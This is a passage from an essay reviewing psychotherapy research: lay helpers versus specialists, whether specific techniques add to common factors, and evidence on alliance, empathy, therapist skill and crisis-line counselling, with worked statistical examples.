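In the trials where lay helpers matched specialists or beat usual care, researchers had selected the helpers rather than recruiting them at random. In Pakistan, Rahman and colleagues sought peers with certain personal qualities, partly through recommendations from community elders and teachers. *Lay Counselor Delivery of Trauma-Focused Cognitive Behavioral Therapy (TF-CBT)* (Godfrey, George and Lee, 2026) reviewed ten trials of lay counsellors who treated traumatised children. In one Kenyan trial, local leaders nominated teachers and health volunteers who were good with children. In Haiti, counsellors from churches needed their leader's endorsement, some prior training and at least three years' work with local young people.

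Selection can make up for a lot of training. Suppose volunteers' skill follows a bell curve, and the average volunteer is one standard deviation worse than the average psychologist. If a trial takes only the best third of the volunteers, they will average about 1.1 standard deviations above the volunteers' mean, slightly better than the average psychologist. The result would be a tie, although most volunteers would do worse than most psychologists. SUMMIT chose non-specialists partly by how they talked to a mock patient, so it may have selected for interpersonal skill.

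Supervision has a similar effect. In SUMMIT, the helpers without mental health credentials also had closer supervision. If experience and credentials improved scores by one point on the Edinburgh scale, and close supervision did the same, the groups would tie. To separate these effects, researchers would need four groups, made up of helpers with and without credentials, each with and without close supervision. Stein and Lambert complained about this problem in 1984, but also recognised that supervising novices is ethically necessary. An ethics committee might well refuse to approve a group of unsupervised beginners.

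These programmes still depended on credentialed professionals. In SUMMIT the supervisors were expert clinicians, and in Pakistan a specialist supervised the experienced peers who trained and supervised the others. Each professional could reach far more clients this way than by treating them in person. This is a good argument against requiring a licence for everyone who delivers help, but a weak one for doing without licensed people altogether.

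The lay helpers also had a structured treatment to follow, because Ó hAnrachtaigh and colleagues included only trials with a treatment manual. Stein and Lambert concluded in 1984 that beginners could quickly learn behavioural treatments for specific problems and get results similar to those in the wider literature. Lay helpers can also follow a treatment faithfully. *Comparing Fidelity Outcomes of Paraprofessional and Professional Delivery* reports comparable fidelity when home visitors and mental health professionals delivered a CBT course for preventing perinatal depression. In SUMMIT, the non-specialists had higher fidelity scores than the specialists, perhaps because they were supervised more closely and had no old habits to unlearn.

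An advocate of techniques could therefore cite these trials as support, although SUMMIT's fidelity scores didn't predict how depressed the women were at three months. Every provider had passed a competence test, so the scores may not have varied enough to predict it. The trial also can't show what would have happened if the nurses had only listened, because none of them was asked to.

Finally, someone other than the lay helpers decided who was suitable for treatment. SUMMIT excluded people with active suicidal intent, psychosis, mania or substance misuse, and the researchers referred 22 people to specialised care before the trial began. Ó hAnrachtaigh and colleagues left out trials whose participants also had severe mental illness. SUMMIT didn't exclude people for severe depression, so its lay helpers weren't limited to easy cases. But they didn't have to work out whether a tired, hopeless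 woman was depressed, bipolar or in immediate danger, which is one of the main things psychologists and psychiatrists train for.

This evidence strongly suggests that people don't need a mental health credential to help someone with depression. Selected, supervised nurses with four days of training and a manual did nearly as well as experienced specialists, and large numbers of lay counsellors have done better than usual care. But a trial of 1,230 people is too small to show whether licences prevent rare, serious harm.

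The trials provide even less support for the idea that a good relationship is enough by itself. The closest thing to a test is still Strupp and Hadley's study, in which the professors were warm and had no manual, but that comparison rests on about 30 students. The volunteer on the young woman's listening line may be as warm as any nurse in SUMMIT, but nobody has checked beforehand whether the young woman is in danger, the volunteer has no eight-session plan, and an expert may never hear how the call went.

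## Do specific techniques add to what all therapies share?

The volunteer's lack of a plan matters only if a plan adds something to an hour of kind attention. Researchers have tested whether it does by comparing therapies with each other, comparing structured therapies with plain support, and adding or removing single techniques. They have also checked whether clients do better when therapists follow the treatment manual more closely.

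### Comparing whole therapies

For depression, therapies that use very different techniques get similar results. *Psychotherapies for depression* (2021) combined 331 randomised trials with 34,285 patients in a network meta-analysis, which uses both direct and indirect comparisons. For example, if CBT beats usual care by 0.6 in some trials and interpersonal therapy beats usual care by 0.5 in others, the estimated difference is about 0.1 in favour of CBT, even if no trial has compared the two directly. Of the eight types of therapy in the network, seven, including CBT, interpersonal therapy and behavioural activation, did not differ significantly in how many patients responded. Non-directive supportive counselling, which offers empathy but no plan, did worse than all the others.

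Single trials are usually too small to show whether two therapies are equally good. Cuijpers and colleagues estimate that the smallest difference that matters to depressed patients is about 0.24 standard deviations, and a trial needs 548 patients to detect that reliably. But 46 trials that compared CBT for depression with another therapy averaged 52 patients, enough to detect only a difference of 0.79 or more. That is larger than the 0.59 by which trained lay helpers beat the control groups in poorer countries. Pooling trials partly solves this, but Cuijpers and colleagues warn that there are too few well-run trials to reveal small differences even when pooled.

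They also collected meta-analyses for other disorders, and some of the gaps there are bigger. In this table, a positive number means clients did better with the named form of CBT than with other therapies.

| Problem | Treatment | Number of comparisons | Difference, *d* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | CBT | 41 | −0.01 (−0.10 to 0.08) |
| Anxiety disorders | CBT | 13 | 0.14 (−0.08 to 0.35) |
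| Psychotic disorders | CBT | 22 | 0.16 (0.04 to 0.28) |
| Eating disorders | CBT | 11 | 0.31 (0.16 to 0.46) |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | Trauma-focused CBT | 10 | 0.48 (0.14 to 0.83) |

Supporters of common factors object that many such comparisons are unfair. They want to count only bona fide therapies, meaning treatments that have a psychological basis, that therapists offer to clients in practice, and that trained therapists deliver. Relaxation classes designed as a weak comparison for CBT wouldn't qualify. Some evidence supports this objection. A 1998 meta-analysis found CBT more effective for depression than other therapies, but when Wampold and his colleagues compared it only with bona fide alternatives, it was no better.

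Sanders's doctoral thesis, *The Dodo Bird, The Archbishop, and The Squirrel* (2026), applied this restriction to trials in people with diagnosed disorders. At the end of treatment, the average gap between two bona fide therapies was 0.27. It was 0.18 for depression, 0.20 for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), 0.29 for anxiety disorders and 0.35 for trauma disorders.

These figures are upper limits, because Sanders averaged the size of the gaps regardless of which therapy won. Even two identical therapies would rarely finish exactly level. In trials with 52 clients, the average gap between them would be about

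0.8 × √(4/52) ≈ 0.22.

So the depression figure is roughly what we might expect if the therapies work equally well, but the trauma figure is harder to explain by chance.

Sanders also found that therapies from the same family, such as two versions of CBT, differed by 0.24 on average, and therapies from different families by 0.28. Choosing between two versions of CBT may therefore matter about as much as choosing between CBT and a therapy from another family, so a standard that only required a chatbot to "use CBT" would guarantee little.

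### Obsessive-compulsive disorder

People with OCD have unwanted thoughts and perform rituals to relieve the anxiety. In exposure and response prevention, someone who fears germs touches a door handle and then doesn't wash their hands. Like the man who stays on the train, the client finds out what happens when they don't do what usually relieves the anxiety.

*Pharmacological and psychotherapeutic interventions for management of obsessive-compulsive disorder in adults* (Skapinakis, Caldwell and colleagues, 2016) pooled 54 trials in a network meta-analysis. Some trials included a "psychological placebo", such as relaxation or stress management, which offers a therapist's attention without the techniques thought to matter for OCD. This placebo didn't do significantly better than a placebo pill. Behavioural therapy, which includes exposure and response prevention, beat the pill by 14.5 points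 on a symptom scale from 0 to 40, and cognitive therapy beat it by 13.4.

Surprisingly, CBT, which combines the two, beat the pill by only 5.4 points and did no better than the psychological placebo. One extreme trial may explain this. In it, behavioural therapy beat a waiting list by 31 points, which made waiting lists look very poor throughout the network. Several CBT trials had also used waiting lists, so beating them was only weak evidence for CBT. When Skapinakis and colleagues removed all the waiting-list trials, CBT did about as well as the other two therapies and significantly better than the psychological placebo.

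The small gap Sanders found for OCD doesn't contradict this. Sanders compared only bona fide therapies, which mostly meant comparing one serious treatment with another, so the result can't show how much worse clients would do with attention alone.

The evidence on OCD has its own weaknesses. Twelve of the 15 psychotherapy trials in the network allowed patients to stay on antidepressants, so we don't know how well the techniques work without them. Reid, Fineberg and colleagues (2021) complain in *Obsessive-compulsive disorder* that trials are often too small, ignore medication and rely on waiting lists as controls. One advantage for researchers is that people with OCD seldom get much better on their own. Rigby, Fisher and colleagues (2021) analysed 24 trials in *A clinical significance analysis of manualised psychological interventions for obsessive-compulsive disorder* and found that treated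 patients improved by 1.28 standard deviations and control patients by only 0.30.

### Taking a therapy apart

Comparing whole therapies can't show which part of a therapy helped. Researchers therefore run component studies, in which two groups get the same treatment except for one technique. To test exposure, they could give half of a group of people with panic disorder the full treatment and the other half everything except the exposure exercises, such as train rides.

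In 2001, Ahn and Wampold pooled 27 studies that compared a therapy with and without a particular component, and found no sign that the extra component helped. In 2013, Bell and colleagues pooled 66 such studies and found that removing a component made no significant difference, but adding one to an existing therapy brought a small benefit, which seemed to grow after treatment ended. A later reanalysis did not reproduce the growth. The benefit is also open to question because researchers who add something to a therapy usually believe in it.

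Cuijpers and colleagues then examined 16 component studies of treatments for depression. Full treatments beat treatments with one component missing by 0.21, which was statistically significant. But hardly any of the studies were big enough to be informative alone. In 16 of the 22 comparisons, researchers recruited fewer than a tenth of the participants they needed. A trial that small would detect a real effect only about one time in seven, so we would expect a long run of "no difference" results even if most techniques worked.

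The one study with enough participants found that adding training in managing emotions to CBT helped. Three other studies found that adding behavioural activation helped depressed people who were learning to question their thoughts. For the young woman, this would mean ringing a friend each week as well as examining the thought that nobody would miss her.

Chambless warned that averaging across disorders can mislead, and averaging across techniques can mislead in the same way. If four of 20 techniques each add 0.5 standard deviations and the rest add nothing, the average is only 0.1, but a therapist who dropped those four would do clients real harm.

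*Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* proposes factorial trials, in which researchers decide at random, separately for each technique, whether a client will receive it. With three techniques and 800 clients, about 400 clients get each technique and about 400 don't, so all 800 contribute to all three tests. Three ordinary trials with the same statistical power would need 2,400 clients. A factorial trial can also show whether two techniques work better together, although it needs many more clients for that.

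### Support without a plan

Of the treatments researchers have studied, supportive therapy is the most like talking to a kind volunteer with no plan, although trained therapists usually provide it. In 2012 Cuijpers and his colleagues published a meta-analysis of 31 studies of supportive therapy for depression. According to National Elf Service's *Non-directive supportive therapy is effective for adult depression, according to new meta-analysis*, supportive therapy reduced depression by 0.58 standard deviations more than control conditions did, and by 0.20 less than other psychological treatments did. If the standard deviation on the PHQ-9 is 6, the gap between supportive therapy and other treatments is 1.2 points.

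The shortfall disappeared when the researchers controlled for allegiance, meaning a researcher's belief that one treatment is better. Someone who helped develop CBT may, without meaning to cheat, give the CBT therapists better training and more supervision, and tell the supportive therapists not to answer when a client asks for advice. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* mentions another possible effect of allegiance, that disappointing results stay unpublished.

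Allegiance could easily produce a gap of 0.20. Cuijpers and colleagues cite a review of 29 meta-analyses in which allegiance correlated with outcome at 0.26, equivalent to a *d* of 0.54. In Sanders's data, the gap between two therapies at the end of treatment grew by 0.05 for each point of difference in their allegiance scores.

But statistically controlling for allegiance can also erase a real difference. If structured therapy is better, researchers who have seen it work will tend to favour it, so their allegiance will correlate with its better results without causing them. So the 2012 analysis, where the gap disappeared under this control, doesn't prove that support alone is just as good.

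The 2021 network meta-analysis is more informative on this point, because supportive counselling still did worse when the researchers included only trials with a low risk of bias. Some evidence suggests that allegiance biases results through poor methods, such as letting assessors know who got which treatment. If so, the low-bias trials should be largely free of its effects. Counselling still beat usual care by 0.32 in the full network, so a kind listener with no plan seems to help. Counselling's disadvantage against other therapies may also fade. *Comparing Bona Fide Psychotherapies of Depression in Adults with Two Meta-Analytical Approaches* (Braun, Gregor and Tran, 2013) found some evidence that supportive therapies were weaker at the end of treatment, but no significant differences at follow-up.

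Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy*, reviewed 50 studies that compared humanistic therapies, including Rogers's, with other treatments. They expected unfair comparisons to explain the humanistic therapies' weaker results. The comparisons did look unfair, since few of the researchers favoured the humanistic therapy and only about half of the humanistic treatments were bona fide. Yet the researchers' allegiance made a significant difference in only two of five outcome comparisons, and bona fide status in one.

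The problem being treated seemed to matter more. At the end of treatment, clients of other therapies were ahead of humanistic clients by about 0.56 in studies of anxiety disorders and 0.16 in the remaining studies. The comparison treatment also mattered, as humanistic therapies trailed CBT by about 0.28 but were, if anything, ahead of other treatments. Schünemann and colleagues chose these two analyses after the fact, and anxiety studies no longer stood out at follow-up, which had data from only 30 studies instead of 47.

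In trials with people who have psychotic disorders, supportive counselling did as well as other therapies, but befriending, which is mostly friendly conversation about everyday things, did worse than those therapies by 0.37. Even without a structured plan, a trained counsellor may therefore provide something that friendly conversation does not.

### Following the manual

If specific techniques account for much of therapy's benefit, clients should improve more when therapists follow them closely (adherence) and use them skilfully (competence). In 2010, Christian Webb and two colleagues pooled 36 studies and found hardly any sign of this. Schünemann and colleagues, quoting a later summary, give the effect sizes as 0.04 for adherence and 0.14 for competence.

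These numbers are evidence against the technique view, but weaker evidence than they appear. As in SUMMIT, selection and training may have left too little variation in fidelity to predict outcomes. Therapists also adjust treatment to their clients, which can hide a technique's benefit. Suppose easy clients need four exposure exercises and improve by 8 points, while hard clients need eight and improve by 5. Without exposure, both would improve by 1 point. Exposure helps both groups in this example, even though the clients who do more of it improve less.

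Schünemann and colleagues mention that strict adherence may also weaken the alliance and make clients resist. If the man on the train has just heard that his father is ill, a therapist who insists on the day's exposure exercise may score well for adherence, but the man may quit therapy. A rater who only ticks off the steps in the manual would miss this harm.

Because the correlations are weak, a high fidelity score is poor evidence that a particular client will get better. But the weak correlations don't show that a therapist could leave the techniques out, because almost all the therapists in these studies used them to some degree.

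### Why a tie doesn't reveal the cause

Giotakos reasons that because therapies generally don't differ in effectiveness, the factors they share must contribute significantly. This is a common inference, but two therapies can be equally effective while working in different ways, like the two blood-pressure drugs in DeRubeis's example.

Depression affects how people think, what they do and how they get on with others, and a change in one can lead to changes in the others. If the young woman rings a friend who is clearly delighted to hear from her, she may stop believing that nobody would miss her. If she questions that belief first, she may feel able to ring. Behavioural activation and cognitive therapy could therefore work equally well, each through its own technique.

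There is some evidence of this kind of spread. In a meta-analysis of 26 studies described by Cuijpers and colleagues, CBT reduced unhelpful thinking, but other therapies and antidepressants generally reduced it about as much. Perhaps unhelpful thinking keeps people depressed and every good treatment eventually changes it, or perhaps it is just another symptom that lifts when the depression does. The meta-analysis can't show which explanation is right.

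Two therapies can also have the same average results but help different clients. For example, out of 100 depressed people, 30 might recover with either CBT or interpersonal therapy, 20 only with CBT, 20 only with interpersonal therapy, and 30 with neither. A trial would find a 50% recovery rate for both therapies, even though the choice of technique would decide whether 40 of the 100 recovered. If someone could match each client to the right therapy, 70% would recover.

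None of this is evidence for specific techniques. Therapies might produce equal results because they all offer a good relationship and a believable explanation.

### Dividing up the credit

The 2012 meta-analysis of supportive therapy estimated that 33.3% of improvement came from events outside therapy, 49.6% from common factors and 17.1% from specific factors, according to National Elf Service. These figures look better founded than the 1992 chart because they come from trials. The outside share was the improvement in control groups, the common share was the extra improvement with supportive therapy, and the specific share was whatever other therapies added.

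The ratio of 49.6 to 17.1 is the same as the ratio of 0.58 to 0.20, so the specific share depends directly on the gap between supportive and other therapies. The 95% interval for that gap was 0.08 to 0.32, so if the other two parts stay fixed, the specific share could be anywhere from about 8% to 25%. If allegiance explains the whole gap, the specific share is zero. The researchers concluded in 2012 that techniques contribute little at best to recovery from mild to moderate depression. In 2019, Cuijpers and colleagues wrote that neither this meta-analysis nor any other could provide true estimates of the shares.

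Better trials wouldn't show what percentage of improvement comes from relationship and what percentage from technique, because the effect of one can depend on the other. Suppose the man on the train would improve by 2 points on an anxiety scale with no help and by 4 with a warm helper who has no plan. With a cold helper who has a good plan, he would improve by only 2, because he wouldn't board the train for someone he didn't trust. With a warm helper who has a good plan, he would improve by 10.

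Together, warmth and the plan add 8 points. The plan gets credit for 6 of them if we add it to a warm helper, but warmth gets credit for all 8 if we add it to the plan. Both calculations are correct, and no fact determines which order is right.

de Felice, Giuliani and colleagues (2019) make the same objection to the usual claim that common factors explain 30% to 70% of the variation in outcomes and specific factors 5% to 15%. Such figures assume that the two are independent. *Cross-sectional correlations of specific techniques and common factors* (2025) gives some reason to doubt this. In 53 pairs of therapists and patients, those who reported more use of a therapy's distinctive techniques in their last session also tended to report more of the processes that therapies share, such as working on solutions to problems. Part of this may be a halo effect, since people who liked a session may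 give it high marks for everything.

### Is the distinction worth keeping?

In their 2019 review, Cuijpers and colleagues concluded that nobody knows whether therapies work through common factors, specific factors or both. They think both probably play a part, in ways too complicated for simple models of cause and effect. They also say that after five decades and hundreds of studies, the field is still in something like a pilot phase, because researchers have mostly measured what correlates with recovery and seldom tested what causes it.

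Zilcha-Mano (2025), in *Almost 90 Years of Common Factors*, goes further and argues that the division is arbitrary, because the same ingredient can play either role. Her main example is the alliance. If the young woman trusts people easily, the psychologist can rely on that trust to get her to try a difficult task, and the alliance works as a common factor. But suppose she expects rejection and goes quiet after the psychologist makes a clumsy remark. If the psychologist notices, asks about it and resolves the problem, she may learn that a relationship can survive a disappointment. The alliance is then the target of a specific technique, and manuals exist for repairing it.

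Zilcha-Mano separates what clients bring to therapy from what changes during it. Her research group found that patients who began with less insight into how they relate to others benefited more from treatment, and that patients whose insight grew during treatment also did better. Researchers who measured insight only once, halfway through, would be unable to tell a low starting point from a lack of progress, and could easily conclude that insight doesn't matter.

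She worries that therapists who think of the alliance as something every therapy has anyway may not bother to learn how to repair it. This worry seems justified in practice, but calling the alliance a specific technique in some sessions doesn't prove that it causes clients to improve. Seeing it as a technique does weaken the contrast between a technique standard and a relational one. Noticing that a client has gone quiet and asking why is a skill a helper can learn, practise and do well or badly, much like planning an exposure exercise.

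### Problems that seem to need a particular technique

PTSD has the largest gap in the table, but it is hard to say which technique is responsible. In eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing (EMDR), clients recall the trauma while following a therapist's moving finger with their eyes. One meta-analysis found an advantage of 0.43 for EMDR over CBT, but in Sanders's five comparisons the advantage was 0.16 and could have been due to chance. Clients revisit the memory in both EMDR and trauma-focused CBT, so this may be what helps them, with or without the eye movements.

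The results for young people are less clear. *Dismantling Psychological Interventions for Youth with Complex Trauma* combined 39 studies of PTSD symptoms and found that trauma-focused CBT beat inactive controls by 1.06 and EMDR beat them by 0.85. A package that included non-trauma-focused CBT beat them by 0.93. The treatments did not differ significantly from each other, but the 0.93 estimate could plausibly be as low as 0.17 or as high as 1.70, so this is weak evidence that treatment for children can leave out work on traumatic memories.

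The case for a specific technique is at least as strong for OCD, because relaxation and a therapist's attention helped so little. For eating disorders, CBT's advantage of 0.31 was consistent across trials, although some of the comparison treatments may not have been bona fide therapies.

Anxiety disorders are a mixed group. For social anxiety, Cuijpers and colleagues cite a network meta-analysis in which CBT beat psychodynamic therapy (which explores unconscious conflicts and past relationships) by 0.56. But psychodynamic therapy did not differ significantly from exposure combined with social skills training, which counts against the view that exposure is what matters. None of these comparisons tested panic on trains. Still, humanistic therapies did so much worse in the anxiety studies at the end of treatment that the man would be wise to choose a helper who will get him to stay on the train.

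The young woman has more choice. The trials give her some reason to choose behavioural activation, cognitive therapy or interpersonal therapy over support alone, but little reason to prefer one of the three to the others. The 2021 network meta-analysis suggests that she may reasonably choose among them by preference and availability. If the volunteer could also help her plan one phone call to a friend and ask the next week how it went, that would be a small step towards behavioural activation, and the volunteer could take it without being any less kind.

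## Do relational behaviours cause improvement, and can they be rated?

Researchers can test a weekly phone call to a friend by adding it to half their clients' treatment. Kindness is harder to test, because they can hardly assign half their clients to a cold therapist. So most studies measure how well clients get on with their therapists, and check whether those who get on best also improve most.

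### Alliance, empathy and outcome

On average, they do. In 2018, Flückiger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome across 295 samples with about 30,000 clients. Only 2% of the samples showed a negative correlation. The link also appears in therapies that don't emphasise the relationship. In a stricter analysis that allowed for studies reporting several results each, the correlation was 0.20 for CBT and 0.26 for humanistic therapy, and the difference wasn't significant. The correlation was weaker for people with eating disorders (0.15) or substance use disorders (0.14). For therapy by phone or over the internet, it was 0.275, almost the same as face to face.

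Later work has done little to change this. In *Psychotherapy Works*, Flückiger, Willutzki and colleagues (2024) report that the alliance predicts outcome about as well in therapy with children, couples, families and groups.

Empathy has a similar record. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2018), in *Therapist empathy and client outcome*, pooled 82 samples with 6,138 clients and found a correlation of 0.28 between empathy and outcome (95% interval 0.23 to 0.33). Results varied considerably between studies. Ratings of how empathic the therapist seemed predicted outcome better than tests of how accurately the therapist identified the client's feelings. This fits the idea that therapy helps through what clients perceive, but clients who feel better may also rate their therapists as more empathic.

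Alliance and empathy each explain about 8% of the variance in outcome, but we can't add them to get 16%. They overlap, as *Therapeutic alliance, empathy, and genuineness in individual adult psychotherapy* (2018) found in a meta-analysis of 53 studies. If they correlated with each other at 0.5, for example, together they would explain

2 × 0.28² / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.105,

or about 10%.

### Which comes first?

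Suppose the young woman starts seeing the psychologist in the same week that her noisy neighbour moves out. By the fourth session she is sleeping better, finds it easier to talk, and gives the psychologist full marks on an alliance questionnaire. Her high score would then predict her recovery without having caused any of it.

Flückiger and colleagues looked for signs of this. Alliance scores from the first five sessions, when clients have had less time to improve, correlated with outcome at 0.22. Scores from the end of therapy correlated at 0.30, so improvement may well inflate the later ratings, but the early correlation is still well above zero. They also examined 66 studies that reported the correlation with and without adjustment for other explanations, such as how ill clients were at the start. Adjustment reduced it only from 0.25 to 0.22. That is reassuring, although researchers can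 adjust only for what they have measured, and other influences could still explain part of the correlation.

Within-person studies deal with more of the problem by comparing each client with herself. The client fills in a symptom questionnaire and an alliance questionnaire at every session. Researchers then fit an equation such as

next week's symptoms = *a* + *b* × this week's symptoms + *c* × (this week's alliance − her usual alliance).

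If *c* is negative, she tends to improve more after sessions in which she got on unusually well with her therapist. A trusting temperament can't explain this, because it would raise her usual alliance score as well as this week's. Her symptoms this week can't explain it either, because the equation already includes them. Researchers use a second equation to test the reverse, that a drop in symptoms predicts a better alliance at the next session.

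Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, combined data from individual participants in 17 such studies. Over the first seven sessions, a better alliance than usual predicted fewer symptoms at the next session, and fewer symptoms predicted a better alliance. Feeling understood could therefore help a client improve, and improving could make her trust the therapist more, which could help her improve further. Webb and colleagues (2014), as summarised in *The impact of working alliance in managing youth anxiety and depression*, also found that the alliance predicted later change in depression and that clients who had already improved had better alliances.

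This method can't rule out causes that change over time. If a friend gets back in touch on the day of the third session, the young woman may like that session more and also feel better the following week. Within-person studies make it less likely that the alliance is only a by-product of recovery, but they aren't experiments.

Medical researchers have come closer to testing by experiment whether warmth causes improvement. *Healing in a Social Context* points out that because a placebo has no specific effects, researchers can give everyone the same one and vary only the practitioner's warmth. Therapists can't separate technique from relationship so cleanly, because they need a relationship to deliver any technique. In 2008, Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues gave sham acupuncture to people with irritable bowel syndrome. After three weeks, 62% of those with a warm, attentive practitioner reported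 adequate relief, compared with 44% of those with a businesslike one and 28% of those on a waiting list. Because the researchers assigned patients to these groups at random, the practitioner's manner probably caused the difference. But the warm practitioners also spent much longer with patients at the first visit, and bowel complaints may respond differently from depression.

### How much the therapist matters

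If relational skill matters, some therapists should get better results than others with the same treatment. The therapist effect is the share of the variation in clients' outcomes that depends on which therapist they saw. Anderson, Crowley and colleagues (2015), in *Therapist facilitative interpersonal skills and training status*, cite Wampold's estimate of 6% to 9% but acknowledge that some researchers have found no therapist effect.

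The square roots of these percentages give the spread in therapists' average results, measured in standard deviations of client outcomes. A therapist effect of 6% means a standard deviation of √0.06 ≈ 0.24 between therapists, and 9% means 0.30. Clients of a therapist who is better than about 84% of colleagues would therefore finish 0.24 to 0.30 standard deviations better than the average therapist's clients, or about 1.5 to 1.8 points on the PHQ-9. In SUMMIT, the specialists' advantage over the nurses, midwives and doulas was much smaller.

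Good therapists seem to differ from others partly in their alliances with clients. According to *Psychotherapy Works*, therapists who build better alliances on average also get somewhat better results. *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden* cites a meta-analysis in which differences in alliance between therapists affected outcomes more than differences among a single therapist's clients. An agreeable client could explain one good alliance, but not why one therapist has better alliances with 50 clients than a colleague has with another 50, unless the clinic gives that therapist easier clients.

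An employer could look for good therapists by tracking their clients' outcomes, but this takes a long time. If the therapist effect is 6%, and a clinic ranks its therapists on their average results with 20 clients each, real differences between therapists account for only

20 × 0.06 / (1 + 19 × 0.06) ≈ 0.56,

or 56%, of the variation in those averages. The rest is luck in which clients they happened to see. With 100 clients each, the figure rises to 86%. A test that identified good therapists before they saw anyone would be much more useful.

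### Difficult clients on film

Timothy Anderson, a psychologist at Ohio University, developed one. His team took eight difficult moments from recordings of real therapy sessions and had actors re-enact them on film. One client is angry and insists that the therapist can't help. Another is silent and doesn't know what to talk about. A third is confused and seems to go along with everything but quietly controls the conversation. A fourth tells the therapist off. After each clip, which lasts about a minute, the person taking the test replies aloud as if to the client.

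Two clinicians rate the recorded replies for qualities such as warmth, empathy, persuasiveness and hopefulness. Someone who answers the angry client by listing their qualifications would probably score badly, and would do better by asking what has been missing so far and sounding as though they want to know. Everyone responds to the same clients, so nobody scores higher by getting an easier one.

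Anderson calls these abilities facilitative interpersonal skills. *The specificity of psychotherapeutic competence* (Fiorentino Polipo, Springinsfeld and colleagues, 2026) lists eight in the current version of the test, including verbal fluency and the ability to repair a strained alliance. The test also includes persuasiveness and raising hope, so it covers more than kindness. So does Wampold's model, in which a helper has to offer an explanation that the client will accept.

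*Therapist effects* (2009) tried the test on 25 therapists who had seen 1,141 clients at a university counselling centre. Clients of higher-scoring therapists improved more. The therapists' own ratings of their social skills didn't predict improvement. In a study published in 2016, Anderson's group tested trainees at the start of their course and followed the clients they saw more than a year later. High scorers got better results in short therapies but not in long ones.

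### Skill against training

Anderson and colleagues also ran a trial comparing interpersonal skill with professional training, inspired by Strupp and Hadley's comparison of therapists with professors. Strupp later regretted not matching his two groups on warmth beforehand. Anderson's team measured social skills in advance and recruited both skilled and less skilled helpers, with and without clinical training.

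Fifty-six doctoral students applied to be helpers. The researchers kept those who scored in the top or bottom quarter on a questionnaire about their social skills and gave them the film test. To count as highly skilled, a helper had to be in the top quarter on the questionnaire and above average on the film test. Of the 23 helpers chosen, 11 had completed at least two years of a clinical psychology programme. The other 12 had no clinical training and were studying subjects such as biology, chemistry and history.

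The clients were undergraduates who had a diagnosable disorder but hadn't been looking for help. The researchers screened 2,713 students to find them, and paid those who took part. They randomly assigned the clients to a type of helper or to no treatment. They briefed the helpers for 45 minutes on procedures, gave them no advice on technique, and asked them to help in whatever way they thought useful. The helpers then met each client for seven weekly sessions.

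The clients' average scores on the OQ-45, a 45-item questionnaire on distress, relationships and daily functioning, were as follows. Lower scores are better.

| Group | Clients | Before | After | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly skilled helper | 20 | 87.8 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Less skilled helper | 25 | 81.5 | 67.9 | 66.4 |
| No treatment | 20 | 80.8 | 71.3 | 71.4 |

Clients of highly skilled helpers improved by 27 points, about twice as much as clients of less skilled ones. On five of the seven outcome measures, clients of less skilled helpers did not do significantly better than students who got no treatment. Clients also rated their alliance with highly skilled helpers higher from the first session. Clinical training made no significant difference to clients' outcomes.

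This is the most direct comparison so far between training and relational skill, but it is small. About half of the 45 treated clients saw a trained helper, so the 95% interval around the effect of training extends about 0.59 standard deviations either way. The trial could easily have missed a training advantage of half a standard deviation. None of the helpers had finished professional training, so the trial can't show what a licence adds. Training also had little chance to help, because nobody asked the trained students to deliver a particular treatment.

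The result for skill is less certain than it looks in the table. The skilled helpers' clients started out 6 points worse, and unusually high scores tend to fall on their own. On final scores alone, these clients did better by about 0.32 standard deviations (interval −0.27 to 0.91). On another symptom questionnaire, both groups improved by about the same amount. However, clinicians who interviewed the clients, apparently without knowing how skilled their helpers were, also saw more improvement in the skilled helpers' clients.

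The table also leaves out 14 people who quit early. Seven were in the untreated group, six had less skilled helpers and one had a highly skilled helper. Three of the six quit after a phone call with their helper to arrange the first appointment. If less skilled helpers cause people to quit, comparing only those who stayed may underestimate the harm.

Even if the skill effect is real, we don't know which skill produced it. The researchers didn't rate what the helpers did in their sessions, so the high scorers may have been more empathic, or just more confident and talkative. In this trial, the self-report questionnaire predicted improvement on the OQ-45 and the film test didn't, the reverse of what Anderson's group had found in 2009. A licensing board couldn't rely on that questionnaire, because applicants might not rate their own social skills honestly.

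Professional courses don't reliably teach these skills. Fiorentino Polipo and colleagues report that targeted exercises can improve them, but studies of ordinary therapy courses disagree. One found higher scores among students further into a five-year clinical psychology programme, while another followed students over time and found no improvement. Fiorentino Polipo and colleagues plan to compare students of psychotherapy, nursing, teaching and technical subjects at three stages of their education, which should show whether therapy courses build these skills more than other courses.

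### What observers heard on crisis lines

Crisis lines resemble the listening line the young woman might ring more than Anderson's trial does. In a 2007 study by Brian Mishara and colleagues, observers listened silently to 2,611 calls to 14 centres in an American suicide prevention network and rated what the helpers did and how the callers' state changed during the call.

In the 1,431 crisis calls, callers tended to improve more when helpers showed empathy and respect, made good contact, and worked with the caller to solve the problem. Active listening, which consists largely of reflecting and clarifying what the caller says, was not significantly related to improvement. The study also found that helpers didn't systematically assess suicide risk and occasionally responded in unacceptable ways. A volunteer might therefore comfort the young woman without finding out whether she was in danger.

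One weakness of the ratings is that an observer who heard a caller calm down may have judged the helper more empathic as a result. Some callers are also easier to be warm to, and callers who feel better at the end of a call may not feel better the next day.

Madelyn Gould and colleagues provided stronger evidence in 2013. They randomised the order in which 17 centres received a two-day workshop on suicide intervention. In 1,507 monitored calls from suicidal people, callers who spoke to trained counsellors were more likely to seem less depressed, less suicidal and more hopeful by the end. The training probably helped, but it is less clear how, because few of the counsellors' behaviours changed significantly and their risk assessments didn't become more thorough. Callers did improve more when counsellors explored their reasons for living and the friends or relatives they could turn to.

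### Why counting reflections isn't enough

Other research supports Mishara's result for active listening. Reflections, in which the helper puts into words what the client seems to mean or feel, are the easiest relational behaviour to count. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) pooled 43 samples with 2,710 clients. Whether therapists used reflections, and how often, had virtually no relation to what clients did next, how they rated the session or how they fared by the end of treatment.

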